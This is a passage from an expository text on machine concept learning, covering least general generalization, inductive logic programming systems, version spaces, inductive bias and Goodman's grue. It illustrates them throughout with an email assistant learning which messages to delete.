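Starting from Ana, the algorithm keeps "X has emailed X", deletes "X has phoned X" because Ben hasn't, and returns the first rule. The relative LGG would require both conditions, so it would be narrower.

The method is called asymmetric because its result also depends on which example it starts from. It was tested on a puzzle by Michalski in which the learner must discover that a train is eastbound if it has a short, closed car. Starting from the first train and generalizing to the second gave a rule with about 20 conditions, including a car that is both short and closed. The opposite order gave a rule with 14 conditions. It still required a closed car and some short cars, but the closed car didn't have to be short, so the rule no longer included the solution. Plotkin's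 LGG gives the same result in either order.

Muggleton and colleagues also used four datasets on drugs and toxic chemicals to measure how rules change when they are built from more examples. A bottom clause built from one example almost always covered only that example. As the number of examples used to build them rose from one to five, the rules became shorter and covered more of the positive examples, at rates that varied between datasets.

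In later tests, ProGolem was at least as accurate as Golem on two problems that Golem could handle. On problems that Golem could not handle, it performed about as well as Aleph, a widely used system that searches from general to specific. ProGolem had a clear advantage when the correct rule was long and complex. A search that adds one condition at a time has to get through a huge number of short rules before it reaches a long one, whereas ProGolem starts from a bottom clause, which is already long.

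### Learning without negative examples

Golem and its successors need negative examples to detect when a rule is too broad, but users often supply only positive ones. Muggleton and De Raedt describe the two extremes then possible as a rule with no conditions, which covers everything, and the list of examples itself.

A common remedy is the *closed-world assumption*, which treats every unlisted instance as negative. It works in the family example, where it produces 23 negative pairs and the daughter rule covers none of them. It fails for the email assistant because all 30 kinds of email that the user didn't mark for deletion would become negative examples, and the assistant could learn to delete only the two kinds the user marked. The assumption makes sense when the teacher's list is complete, but a user who wants a machine to generalize usually hasn't written a complete one.

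Muggleton proposed a statistical solution in 1996. Suppose the teacher picks positive examples at random from the concept. If the concept has n equally likely members, each example had a probability of 1/n, and m independent examples had a probability of (1/n)^m. A broad rule therefore makes any particular set of examples less likely. If the learner also believes that each extra bit in a rule's description halves its prior probability, the most probable rule is the one that minimises

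score = length of the rule in bits + m × log₂(number of instances it covers)

This determines how much simplicity to give up for a narrower rule, which the definition of a conservative concept left open. In the number game, suppose the possible numbers are 1 to 100. "Odd numbers" covers 50 of them and "odd numbers from 3 to 19" covers nine. Specifying the two endpoints takes about 12.3 bits, because there are 4,950 ways to choose them. With the four positive examples 3, 5, 13 and 19, the narrower rule saves 4 × log₂(50/9) ≈ 9.9 bits, so "odd numbers" is still better. A fifth positive example in the same range would raise the saving to 12.4 bits, making the narrower rule better. The learner becomes more conservative as more examples fall within the range.

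The calculation depends on the range of numbers the learner assumes is possible. If the numbers ran to 1,000, encoding the endpoints would take 18.9 bits, but four examples would save 23.2 bits, so the learner would choose the narrower rule without a fifth. In richer languages, the learner cannot count the instances a rule covers, so Muggleton's system Progol generates random instances to estimate what share the rule covers.

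Muggleton proved that a learner of this type can reach an arbitrarily low expected error from positive examples alone. The upper bound on its error is only slightly worse than for a learner that also sees negative examples. The theorem depends on random sampling, but people don't usually choose teaching examples at random. For example, a user might show the assistant the three most obvious pieces of junk mail instead of a random sample of everything they want to delete. In this case the bias makes the learned rule too narrow, which is less harmful than making it too broad.

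### Do current systems still start from the narrow end?

Inductive logic programming systems mostly don't search from specific to general, a change that began in the 1990s. Progol builds a bottom clause from one example, but it starts its search from general rules and uses the bottom clause only as a lower limit. According to Riguzzi, Progol's standard score for a rule is the number of positive examples it covers, minus the number of negative examples it covers, minus its length. If length means the number of conditions, the email assistant's narrow rule scores 2 − 0 − 3 = −1, and the broad rule "no attachment" scores 2 − 0 − 1 = 1. Aleph descends from Progol and also uses bottom clauses.

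Popper, which Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel introduced in 2021, is a newer system that does not use bottom clauses. It proposes a program, tests it on the examples, and uses any failure to narrow the search. If the program covers a negative example, Popper rules out every more general program. If it misses a positive example, Popper rules out every more specific one. Subsumption still organises the search, but Popper tries smaller programs first and returns the smallest that works. On the three labelled emails, it would again choose "no attachment".

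A bottom clause can take a lot of computation to build, and in the worst case a learner needs one for each positive example. Systems that rely on bottom clauses also have difficulty learning recursive rules and inventing useful new predicates.

Work in 2025 and 2026 concentrated on shrinking the search space, partly by using background knowledge in a way that resembles the reduction of a relative LGG. If every odd number is an integer, a rule that requires a number to be both an integer and odd contains a redundant condition. Similarly, if C comes directly after B and D directly after C, the condition that B is less than D is redundant. Newer systems can find such relationships in the background knowledge automatically and skip every rule that contains a redundant condition. Adding conditions to a redundant rule leaves it redundant, so finding one such relationship can eliminate a large part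 of the search. Skipping these rules does not make the learner less cautious, because a shorter rule with the same meaning always remains.

Some of these systems also skip rules containing a condition that excludes no negative examples. This saves time and is reasonable if the negative examples are plentiful and representative. With only three labelled emails, such a system would discard the assistant's narrow rule, because the conditions "read" and "old" exclude no negative examples.

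## Version spaces and their two boundaries

Golem, Progol and Popper each return one answer, but several descriptions can fit the same examples. The narrow and the broad rule for deleting email, for instance, both fit the user's three labels. A learner can instead keep every description that fits. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this set the *version space* in his 1978 doctoral thesis at Stanford, and developed the idea in *Generalization as search* (1982).

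For the emails, the version space is small. As in the search from the broad end, a consistent description can't name a sender and has to require no attachment. Each of the other two slots can hold either the value that the positive examples share or "any". Of the 136 descriptions in the language, four remain:

- (any, read, none, old)
- (any, any, none, old)
- (any, read, none, any)
- (any, any, none, any)

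Larger languages have too many consistent descriptions to list, so Mitchell proposed storing only the two boundaries of the set. The *specific boundary*, S, contains the most specific members, those that aren't more general than any other member. The *general boundary*, G, contains the most general members. In this example, S contains only (any, read, none, old) and G contains only (any, any, none, any).

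### Why two boundaries can be enough

Every description between the two boundaries is consistent with the examples. Suppose a description h is at least as general as some member of S and at most as general as some member of G. Then h covers every positive example because the member of S does, and it covers no negative example because the member of G covers none.

Every consistent description must also lie between a member of S and a member of G. In a finite language, a learner can start from any consistent description and repeatedly move to a narrower consistent one until none exists. The last description reached is a member of S. Moving to broader consistent descriptions ends at a member of G in the same way.

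In an infinite language, it may be possible to keep generalizing a description forever without making it inconsistent. Suppose each description is a range of ages that includes both endpoints, and the user has refused to delete an email exactly 5 days old. "From 0 to 4.9 days" is consistent, and so are "from 0 to 4.99 days" and "from 0 to 4.999 days". None of the consistent ranges that start at 0 is the most general, so G doesn't represent them. Allowing "up to but not including 5 days" solves the problem.

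The usual condition, stated in Ganter and Kuznetsov's *Hypotheses and Version Spaces* (2003), is that every chain of descriptions (a set in which any two are comparable) has a most specific and a most general member. Gunter, Ngair and colleagues (1990) show in *The Common Order-Theoretic Structure of Version Spaces and ATMS's* that this is stricter than necessary. Their example is a language of rectangles inside a square, where each side may or may not include its endpoints. The language contains endless chains, yet any finite number of labelled points gives a finite S and a finite G.

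Gunter and colleagues prove that two other requirements are jointly sufficient. First, each labelled example must give finite boundaries. Second, any two descriptions must have a finite set of minimal common generalizations, and every other common generalization must be more general than one of these. The same must hold in the other direction for common specializations.

A language that allows every convex shape, not only rectangles, fails the requirement about single examples. Any straight line through a negative point cuts off a region that excludes the point, and infinitely many such lines exist, so G is infinite. The description logic used for the web page that links to itself also fails the requirement, because a single positive example has no narrowest description in that logic.

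### Candidate elimination

Mitchell's *candidate elimination* algorithm updates both boundaries after each label. For a positive example:

1. Remove every member of G that doesn't cover the example.
2. Replace each member of S that doesn't cover it with that member's minimal generalizations that do.
3. Keep a new member of S only if some member of G is at least as general, and drop it if it is more general than another member of S.

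For a negative example, the two boundaries swap roles:

1. Remove every member of S that covers the example.
2. Replace each member of G that covers it with that member's minimal specializations that don't.
3. Keep a new member of G only if some member of S is at least as specific, and drop it if it is more specific than another member of G.

The learner starts with S as the description that covers nothing and G as the description that covers everything.

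| Label | S | G | Consistent descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | covers nothing | (any, any, any, any) | 136 |
| newsletter: delete | (newsletter, read, none, old) | (any, any, any, any) | 16 |
| shop: delete | (any, read, none, old) | (any, any, any, any) | 8 |
| colleague: keep | (any, read, none, old) | (any, any, none, any) | 4 |

At the last step, G has six minimal specializations that exclude the colleague's email, but only the one that requires an email to have no attachment is at least as general as S.

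The order of the labels can change the intermediate steps but not the final boundaries, because the version space depends only on which labels the user has given. If the colleague's email came second, G would temporarily have two members, "all newsletters" and "everything without an attachment", and the shop's email would then remove the first. Winston's program could learn less from the same examples if they came in an unhelpful order. Candidate elimination avoids this by keeping both explanations of the colleague's email until another label rules one out.

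### Pairs of objects

With email descriptions, S never has more than one member. Mitchell's example uses unordered pairs of objects. Each object has a size (large or small), a color (red, yellow or blue) and a shape (square, circle or triangle). A description gives separate requirements for the two objects but doesn't specify which comes first.

| One object | The other object | In the concept? |
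|---|---|---|
| large red triangle | small blue circle | yes |
| large blue circle | small red triangle | yes |
| large blue triangle | small blue triangle | no |

The learner can match the objects in the first two pairs in two ways. Matching large with large and small with small gives "one object is large and the other is small". Matching triangle with triangle and circle with circle gives "one object is a red triangle and the other is a blue circle". Neither description is more general than the other, so S has two members.

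The negative example contains a large object and a small one, which rules out the description by size. The description by colour and shape is still consistent because neither object is red. S now has one member, while G has two: "one object is red" and "one object is a circle". Twelve descriptions remain between the boundaries.

The negative example also lets the learner accept more pairs. After the two positive examples, only those two pairs satisfied both members of S. Once the description by size is gone, S also covers a red triangle with a blue circle when both are large or both are small, so the number of pairs that every remaining description covers rises from two to four.

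This is a counterexample to a proposition in Ganter and Kuznetsov. They claim that if no other instance satisfies every description that covers all the positive examples, the learner can never unanimously accept a new instance, whatever the negative examples are. The two positive pairs meet this condition, but one negative example leads the learner to unanimously accept two new instances. The proposition holds for consistent examples if the language can join any two descriptions with "and", because a single description then covers the positive examples and nothing else.

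Ganter and Kuznetsov prove that allowing "and" also ensures that S has exactly one member whenever the version space isn't empty, and that the space is empty only if the narrowest description of the positive examples covers a negative one. For the pairs, that member would combine the requirement on size with the one on colour and shape. It would cover only the two labelled positives, and the negative example would not change it.

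### What unanimous classification guarantees

In *unanimous classification*, the learner labels an instance only when every description in the version space gives it the same label. With three labels, the learner sorts the 32 kinds of email as follows.

| Kind of email | Number | Descriptions that cover it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| old, read, no attachment | 4 | all four | delete |
| with an attachment | 16 | none | keep |
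| no attachment, but unread or new | 12 | one or two | undecided |

Mitchell's guarantee is that a unanimous classification is correct if the labels are correct and the language can express the target, which is the concept the teacher has in mind. With correct labels, the target covers every positive example and no negative one, so the version space includes the target if the language can express it. When all the descriptions in the version space classify an email the same way, so does the target.

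This reasoning doesn't involve probability, so the guarantee holds for three labels as well as for 3,000. It also holds however the teacher chooses the examples, whereas Muggleton's result for learning from positive examples assumes that they are sampled at random.

S alone determines which emails the assistant can delete under this rule. Every description in the version space is at least as general as some member of S, so if all the members of S cover an email, every other description does too. If any member of S doesn't cover it, coverage isn't unanimous. Similarly, G determines which emails every description excludes, which are those that no member of G covers.

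An assistant that deletes an email only when every consistent description covers it can therefore ignore G. For the email language, S is the least general generalization (LGG) of the positive examples, so the assistant would delete exactly what the LGG covers. The negative examples are still useful as a check, because if the LGG covers one of them, an assumption has failed. They also separate the 16 kinds to keep from the 12 that remain undecided, which matters if the assistant asks questions.

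The chance of a wrong unanimous verdict can't exceed the chance that at least one of the two assumptions fails. For the user who would rather answer 200 questions than lose a wanted email, being more than 99.5% sure that both assumptions hold is enough. That standard is demanding because even if each label has only a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake among three labels is about 3%, although not every mistake leads to a wrong deletion.

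The assumption about the language can fail without any sign in the three labels. For example, the user may want to delete only old, read emails from newsletters and shops, which the language can't express. All four remaining descriptions also cover old, read emails from the bank, so the assistant wrongly deletes those too. Changing the vocabulary could prevent this error.

A learner could instead pick any consistent description and apply it to every email. Haussler (1989), in *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains*, gives a bound on how risky this is when the teacher draws m examples at random. The probability that any description with an error rate above ε remains consistent is less than

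2 × N × 2^(−εm/2)

Here N is the largest number of ways the language's descriptions can divide 2m instances into covered and uncovered ones. For the emails, N is at most 136. By this bound, about 5,000 labelled emails would give 95% confidence that every remaining description is wrong about at most 1 email in 200, though few users will label that many. The bound requires random examples and correct labels but, unlike Mitchell's guarantee, doesn't require the language to express the target.

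### When the boundaries become too large

For simple conjunctions such as the email descriptions, finding S takes little computation. Haussler (1986) does it in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* by comparing the positive examples one attribute at a time, as in the email example, then checking that the resulting description covers no negative example.

Finding the shortest consistent conjunction is much harder. Haussler shows that it is NP-hard, so a learner that insists on the shortest description may face an impractical search. The narrow description, however, may need more data. Haussler's bound on the number of random examples needed grows at least linearly with the number of attributes for the narrow description, but logarithmically for the shortest.

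G can grow exponentially even in this simple language. Suppose an assistant records 40 yes-or-no attributes, arranged in 20 pairs. The only positive example has "yes" for all 40. Each of 20 negative examples has "no" for both attributes of a different pair and "yes" for everything else. To exclude a negative example, a description must require "yes" for at least one attribute of that example's pair, and a most general description requires exactly one from each pair. There are two choices for each pair, so G has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 members, while S has one.

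The teacher can avoid this explosion by using near misses like Winston's, which are negative examples that differ from S in only one attribute. Each near miss determines which requirement to add, so G keeps a single member. But users rarely choose negative examples this carefully.

Once each example contains two objects, S can grow exponentially as well. Haussler gives a construction that also uses pairs of yes-or-no attributes, which we can call aᵢ and bᵢ:

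- In one positive example, both objects have every attribute. In another, one object has every attribute and the other has none. Together they force a description to place requirements on one object only, and never to require that an attribute be absent.
- For each pair, a positive example contains one object that lacks only aᵢ and another that lacks only bᵢ. A description that required both attributes of the same object would miss this example.
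- For each pair, a negative example contains two objects that both lack aᵢ and bᵢ but have everything else. A description must require one of these attributes to exclude it.

Every consistent description therefore requires exactly one attribute from each pair. With 20 pairs, 2^20 = 1,048,576 descriptions are consistent with the 42 examples. None is more general than another, so S and G each contain the whole version space, and storing the boundaries takes no less space than storing every description.

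Even finding out whether the version space has any members can be difficult. Haussler shows this by translating into examples the *satisfiability problem*, which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, such as "x is true or y is false". The attribute aᵢ stands for the i-th variable being true, and bᵢ for its being false. The positive examples again stop a description from requiring both aᵢ and bᵢ. Each condition becomes a negative example whose two objects lack exactly the attributes that would satisfy it, so a consistent description has to include at least one of those attributes.

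A consistent description exists exactly when the conditions have a solution. Deciding whether such a description exists is therefore NP-complete, even with yes-or-no attributes, two objects per example and no relations between the objects. The difficulty comes from not knowing which object in one example corresponds to which object in another. With one object per example, the procedure for simple conjunctions is fast because no matching is needed.

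### Working without the general boundary

In the example with 40 attributes, 20 negative emails contain the same information as a million members of G. *Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1992) proposed keeping S and replacing G with a list of the negative examples. Learning then takes polynomial time in the amount of data when each attribute's values form a hierarchy, as they do in the email language.

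The list is enough to recover G's classifications. If S doesn't cover a new email, the assistant generalizes S just enough to cover it, then checks the result against the list. For an old, read email from the shop with an attachment, the smallest generalization is (any, read, any, old), which covers the colleague's email. Every broader description also covers the colleague's email, so no consistent description covers the shop's email, and the assistant keeps the shop's email. For a new, unread email from the bank without an attachment, the smallest generalization is (any, any, none, any), which doesn't cover the colleague's email, so the bank's email stays undecided.

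Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (1997), in *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets*, went further and worked directly from the training data, without S or G. Their method relies on the *consistency problem*: given some labelled examples, does any description in the language fit them all? To classify a new email, the assistant can make two checks:

1. Add the email as a negative example. If no description fits, every member of the current version space covers the email.
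2. Add it as a positive example instead. If no description fits, no member covers it.

If both versions have a consistent description, the email is undecided. If neither does, the version space was already empty. This check also works for the age ranges with no most general member, because it doesn't require finding the broadest range that fits the labels.

In *Version spaces and the consistency problem*, Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (2004) prove that a learner can reason efficiently with version spaces exactly when it can solve the consistency problem efficiently. They argue that earlier work on better ways to store version spaces had obscured this. A more compact representation can help with simple conjunctions, where the consistency problem is easy, but it can't make reasoning efficient for descriptions of two-object scenes in general unless P = NP.

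The result also makes version spaces practical for some languages with unmanageable boundaries, such as *halfspaces* and *1-decision lists*. A halfspace gives each attribute a numerical weight and accepts an instance if the weighted total passes a threshold. There are infinitely many possible weights, but a computer can efficiently check whether any of them fit a set of labels. A 1-decision list tests one attribute at a time and returns the answer attached to the first test that succeeds.

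### One wrong label

Efficient computation doesn't protect the learner from a misclick. Suppose the user wants to delete only old, read emails without attachments, which is exactly what S covers. The user then mistakenly marks a new, unread email from the bank for deletion. It has no attachment, so it was among the 12 undecided kinds.

To cover it, S widens from (any, read, none, old) to (any, any, none, any), which is also G. Only one description remains, so by Mitchell's standard the assistant has finished learning. It now deletes 16 kinds of email instead of 4, and it asks no more questions because it has no undecided cases.

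Further deletions can't correct the mistake, because positive examples never make S narrower. If the user later labels one of the 12 wrongly included kinds "keep", no description fits all the labels and the version space becomes empty. This shows that something is wrong, but by then the assistant may have deleted many wanted emails.

A mistaken "delete" on an email with an attachment is easier to detect. S would have to widen to cover attachments, but it would then also cover the colleague's email, so the version space becomes empty at once. The assistant can then stop before acting on the error.

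A mistaken "keep" label can also empty the version space. If the user labels an old, read email from the bank "keep" although they want it deleted, the new negative example is inside S, so every description in the version space covers it and none survives. A mistaken "keep" on an undecided email only narrows G. This can eliminate the target, but it doesn't make an assistant with a single member in S delete anything more.

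When S has several members, however, a positive example mislabelled as negative can cause false acceptances. In the pairs of objects, suppose the teacher meant "one large and one small" and mislabelled the two blue triangles. The learner would discard the correct member of S and then accept a large red triangle with a large blue circle, which isn't in the concept.

An empty version space doesn't show which label is wrong, or whether any is. Ganter and Kuznetsov describe "hopeless" positive examples, for which every description that covers them also covers some negative example. This happens if the user deletes one old, read email from the bank and keeps another of the same kind, perhaps because only the second concerns a mortgage. Both labels are right, but the assistant doesn't record what an email is about.

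More examples help the learner narrow the version space, but they also make it more likely that at least one label is wrong. If each label independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error among 100 labels is about 87%.

### Merging version spaces

Candidate elimination treats a label as a strict requirement. Hirsh's *Incremental Version-Space Merging* instead lets the learner translate each piece of information into a version space of all the descriptions it allows, then intersect that space with the current one.

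With strictly correct labels, merging gives the same result as candidate elimination, because a description fits two batches of labels exactly when it belongs to both version spaces. The learner can compute the intersection from the boundaries by taking minimal generalizations of one member from each S and keeping those that fit within both spaces. For G, it takes maximal specializations instead. The second requirement that Gunter and colleagues identified, about common generalizations and specializations, is the one that guarantees that merging two spaces with finite boundaries produces another space with finite boundaries.

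The advantage is that a piece of information no longer has to be a perfect label. Hirsh's *Learning from Data with Bounded Inconsistency* considers data in which any bad example would become a good one if its description changed slightly. Suppose the assistant is looking for a rule of the form "delete emails that are at least k days old". The user deletes a 29-day-old email but keeps a 30-day-old one, so no value of k fits both.

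Now suppose the recorded ages may be wrong by up to two days. The rule only has to cover some age from 27 to 31 days to fit the deletion, so k can be at most 31. It only has to exclude some age from 28 to 32 days to fit the kept email, so k must be at least 29. Merging the two version spaces leaves k = 29, 30 or 31. The assistant can delete emails at least 31 days old and keep those at most 28 days old, but ages 29 and 30 are undecided.

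Merging weakens the strict version space's guarantee by making it depend on knowing how large an error can be. The learner may still eliminate the target if it allows too little error, or be unable to decide anything if it allows too much. In the four-slot email language, the smallest possible error changes a whole attribute. If each of the three original labels might belong to an email that differs in one slot, merging leaves all 32 kinds of email undecided, including the three that the user labelled.

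Hirsh presents bounded inconsistency as a special case of the noise problem, so it doesn't cover an arbitrary misclick. The bank's new, unread email differs in two attributes from every email the user wanted to delete, so allowing an error in one attribute would not explain the label. Norton and Hirsh (1992), in *Classifier Learning from Noisy Data as Probabilistic Evidence Combination*, treat learning from noisy data as reasoning under uncertainty, using available knowledge about the noise. Probabilities can accommodate more kinds of error, but the learner loses the certainty it had when every hypothesis in the version space agreed.

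A learner can also relax the requirement that one description cover every positive example. Ganter and Kuznetsov discuss a method that takes the narrowest description of each subset of the positives and keeps those that cover no negative example. If the user wrongly marks an old, read email from the bank with an attachment for deletion, the ordinary version space is empty. This method keeps the original narrow rule and adds a description of that one kind of email, so it would delete five kinds instead of four. In a contest to predict which chemicals are toxic, no competing rule beat a program of this type on both correct and false alarms. The method wouldn't help with the new, unread email from the bank, because the broad description that covers all three positives still excludes the colleague's email.

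A learner can instead handle that mistake by enlarging the version space to include descriptions that disagree with a small share of the labels, an option Haussler notes, citing Mitchell. If the assistant allows for one wrong label among the original three, it must consider both (newsletter, read, none, old) and (shop, read, none, old), because either positive example might be mislabeled. No email fits both descriptions, so the assistant deletes nothing.

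One more positive example restores the original deletions. If the user also deletes an old, read email from the bank without an attachment, any description that fits at least three of the four labels must cover two different senders, and therefore all four kinds of old, read email without attachments. If the user then misclicks on the bank's new, unread email, the assistant still deletes only those four kinds, because the narrow rule fits four of the five labels.

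Mitchell's guarantee then holds if at most one label is wrong. Allowing for more errors requires more redundant examples and more computation. For example, to allow for up to three errors among 100 labels, a learner that checked every set of three labels would have to consider 161,700 combinations.

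## How the description language determines what counts as minimal

"Least general" means least general among the descriptions that the language contains. Mitchell's guarantee therefore depends on the language being able to express what the teacher has in mind. The original email language can't express "newsletters or shops", so the assistant also deletes the bank's old, read emails.

### Adding one word

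Suppose the designer adds the term "bulk mail", which covers newsletters and shops. S becomes (bulk mail, read, none, old), which covers only the two kinds of email the user has already deleted. G has two members, (any, any, none, any) and (bulk mail, any, any, any), because either the attachment or the sender could explain why the user kept the colleague's email. No consistent description covers the 8 kinds that have an attachment and come from a colleague or the bank. The other 22 kinds are undecided, including the bank's old, read email.

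The assistant can still generalize. If the user also deletes a new, read newsletter without an attachment, S becomes (bulk mail, read, none, any). It then covers 4 kinds of email, one of which the user has never labelled (a new, read email from a shop). In the original language, the same label would have led the assistant to delete 8 kinds, including two from the bank.

The table compares four languages. Each entry gives the number of kinds that the assistant deletes, keeps and leaves undecided.

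| What the language can express | Descriptions | After three labels | After the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| one sender or any sender | 136 | 4, 16, 12 | 8, 16, 8 |
| the same, plus "bulk mail" | 163 | 2, 8, 22 | 4, 8, 20 |
| any group of senders | 406 | 2, 4, 26 | 4, 4, 24 |
| any set of the 32 kinds | about 4.3 billion | 2, 1, 29 | 3, 1, 28 |

Each language contains all the descriptions in the one above it. Adding descriptions can enlarge the version space but never shrink it, and the descriptions in a larger version space agree on the same emails or fewer. So as long as the smaller language has a consistent description, extending it can stop the assistant from deleting an email but can never cause a new deletion.

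### Why a learner needs a bias

The last language in the table can express any concept the user might have, but the assistant learns nothing from it beyond the labels. Mitchell's textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* (1997) explains why. S is just the list of positive examples, and G covers everything except the negative ones. For every consistent concept that includes an unlabelled kind of email, another consistent concept differs only in leaving that kind out. After three labels, 2²⁹ concepts remain, and exactly half of them cover any given unlabelled kind, so even a majority vote gives no answer.

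Similarity doesn't help either, because any two kinds of email appear together in exactly 2³⁰ of the 2³² possible concepts. By that count, a newsletter is as similar to the bank's email as it is to a shop's. It is more similar to the shop's only if some concepts matter more than others.

Mitchell concludes that a learner with no prior assumptions about the concept has no rational basis for classifying anything it hasn't seen. He defines a learner's *inductive bias* as a minimal set of assumptions that would turn its guesses into deductions from the examples. This gives a way to rank learners from the weakest bias to the strongest:

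- A rote learner stores the labels and answers only for instances it has seen. It needs no assumptions.
- Candidate elimination with unanimous classification assumes that the language can express the concept.
- Find-S, which uses the most specific consistent description to classify everything, also assumes that an instance is negative unless its other knowledge implies otherwise.

An assistant that deletes the emails S covers and leaves the rest acts like Find-S. But if leaving an email in the inbox doesn't count as judging that the user wants it, the assistant needs only the weaker assumption.

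Even the rote learner is unbiased only with respect to the 32 kinds of email, because whoever chose the four attributes had already decided which differences between emails to ignore.

Dietterich, in *Limitations on Inductive Learning*, puts a limit on what any learner can achieve. Suppose the teacher labels m of N possible instances, drawn at random, and the learner should make at most e mistakes over all N instances in at least a share 1 − δ of the possible samples. The number of concepts for which it can succeed is at most

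2^m × [C(N − m, 0) + C(N − m, 1) + … + C(N − m, e)] / (1 − δ)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 32 kinds of email, three labels, one permitted mistake and a success rate of 90%, the limit is 8 × (1 + 29) / 0.9, or 266 concepts out of about 4.3 billion. A designer can influence which 266 they are, but no algorithm can raise the total.

Dietterich also warns against judging a learner by what its language can express. A decision tree can represent any concept over yes-or-no attributes, but a program that learns decision trees can't necessarily learn every such concept, because that would require labels for all the possible instances.

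### Too few distinctions or too many

*Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) distinguishes the strength of a bias from its appropriateness. A bias is strong if it leaves few hypotheses to consider, and appropriate if it leads to correct inferences. The original email language has a strong bias, which is inappropriate for a user who wants to delete only bulk mail.

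If the description language lacks a needed distinction, the learner generalizes too far. More positive examples can't correct this, because they can only widen S. A negative example can expose the problem. If the user rescues an old, read email from the bank, no description in the original language fits all the labels. If the language includes "bulk mail", the same label leaves S unchanged and rules out every description that covers all senders.

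A language with many irrelevant features has the opposite problem, because the narrowest description keeps every accidental similarity between the examples. Suppose the assistant also records 40 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each as random as a coin toss, such as whether the subject line has an even number of letters. Two positive examples will agree on about 20 of them by chance, and S will require all of those matches. Averaged over possible pairs of examples, the probability that another email the user wants deleted meets these accidental requirements is (3/4)⁴⁰, or about 1 in 100,000.

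With m positive examples, this probability is (1 − 2⁻ᵐ)⁴⁰. It rises to 28% with five examples and 96% with ten, so a modest number of positive examples removes most of the accidental conditions. With real features, accidental conditions can be harder to remove. If the user labels only a single week's mail, every positive example shares that week, and more examples from that week will not remove the condition.

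For irreversible deletions, it is safer to err on the side of too many distinctions in the language than too few, but the last row of the table shows the result of taking this advice to the extreme.

### "Or" and hierarchies

Allowing "or" is one way to avoid generalizing from two senders to four. Haussler considers *internal disjunction*, which allows "or" within a single attribute, as in "red or blue or yellow". The third row of the table applies this to senders. After the fourth label, the assistant deletes the same four kinds as it does with "bulk mail", but nobody had to think of that term in advance.

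The drawback of internal disjunction appears when there are more senders. Suppose the assistant also recognizes charities as a type of sender. S lists exactly the senders that appear in the positive examples, so the assistant won't delete a charity's email until the user has deleted one.

In a *feature hierarchy*, each value sits under broader ones, and the learner moves up to the lowest category that contains all the positive values. If "bulk mail" covers newsletters, shops and charities, an email assistant given one newsletter and one shop email as examples of what to delete will also delete a charity's email. Where the designer put charities determines whether that generalization is sensible or a mistake.

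"Or" can also join whole descriptions. Arimura, Ishizaka and colleagues (1992), in *A Generalization of the Least General Generalization*, look for a minimal set of at most k terms that together cover the examples. They illustrate this with five correct statements about joining lists, such as that joining [b] and [a] gives [b, a]. The ordinary LGG allows any result from joining any two lists. With k = 2, the learner can return two narrower patterns:

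- Joining the empty list and a list X gives X.
- Joining a list that starts with A and any other list gives a list that starts with A.

These patterns still allow errors, because the second one checks only the first item of the result. The answer is also no longer unique, since several sets of k terms can be minimal. Arimura and colleagues find one minimal set in polynomial time for a fixed k, provided there are more than k symbols, but computing all the non-redundant sets is intractable unless P = NP.

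For the assistant's first two positive examples, S depends on k. With k = 1, S covers four senders. With k = 2, each example gets its own description, so S is just the list of two kinds. The examples don't determine which value of k to use.

### Goodman's "grue"

The languages so far differ in how many distinctions they make. Nelson Goodman showed that two languages can make equally many distinctions and still support opposite predictions. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* presents it, something is "grue" if it is examined before a certain future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which imply different colors for every emerald first examined after t.

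In an email version, a "shank" is an email that comes from a shop if it arrives before New Year's Day, and from a bank if it arrives on or after that day. A "bop" is the reverse. In December the user deletes two emails from shops, and an assistant generalizes using the narrowest sender term its language has for them. If its language has "shop" and "bank", it learns to delete emails from shops. If its language has "shank" and "bop", it learns to delete shanks, so on New Year's Day it starts deleting emails from banks.

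Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words the language starts with, so the date in the definition of "shank" doesn't make it a trick. In a language that starts with "shank" and "bop", "shop" needs a date: a shop email is a shank before New Year's Day and a bop afterwards. In *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, Speaks (2006) reviews the usual attempts to disqualify "grue". Banning words whose definitions refer to a time fails because any word can be defined that way. Banning words defined through other colour words fails because "green" can be defined from "grue" and "bleen", the counterpart of "bop". A third proposal is to allow only natural properties, but a learner would then need some way to recognise them.

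Giving the assistant both vocabularies is safe but unhelpful, again because there are too many distinctions. S then contains both "shop" and "shank", and no email is both from New Year's Day onward, so the assistant stops deleting anything.

The same difficulty affects a preference for simple rules. "Delete shanks" is as short as "delete shop emails" in a language that has a word for each. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that description length depends on the encoding, so which hypotheses are simple does too. Muggleton's score for learning from positive examples, which counts the bits in a rule, therefore depends on the choice of code. Whether one rule is more general than another depends on whether one set of emails contains the other, not on what the sets are called, but the language still determines which sets are candidates.

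Goodman's own answer was *entrenchment*. People have used "green" in far more past predictions than "grue", so when two hypotheses have the same record, he prefers the one with the better entrenched words. This can seem unsatisfying for emeralds, which don't depend on how people talk. It is more convincing for the email assistant, because the concept it has to learn is in the mind of a person who thinks in terms of shops and banks. The history of those words is therefore evidence about the concept, though fallible, since users can also have private categories that no common word describes.

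### Can the learner find its own language?

Even a competent designer who chooses the vocabulary has to make the assumption before the user has supplied any labels, and making the vocabulary small isn't enough. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, use an example with the numbers 0 to 18, where arithmetic wraps around at 19. A rule maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. "Leave x unchanged" fits and maps 0 to 0, while x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits equally well and maps 0 to 9. The first rule belongs to the 361 straight-line rules, and the second to a family of 361 cubics with the same leading terms. Both families are equally small, but a learner restricted to the wrong one will fail.

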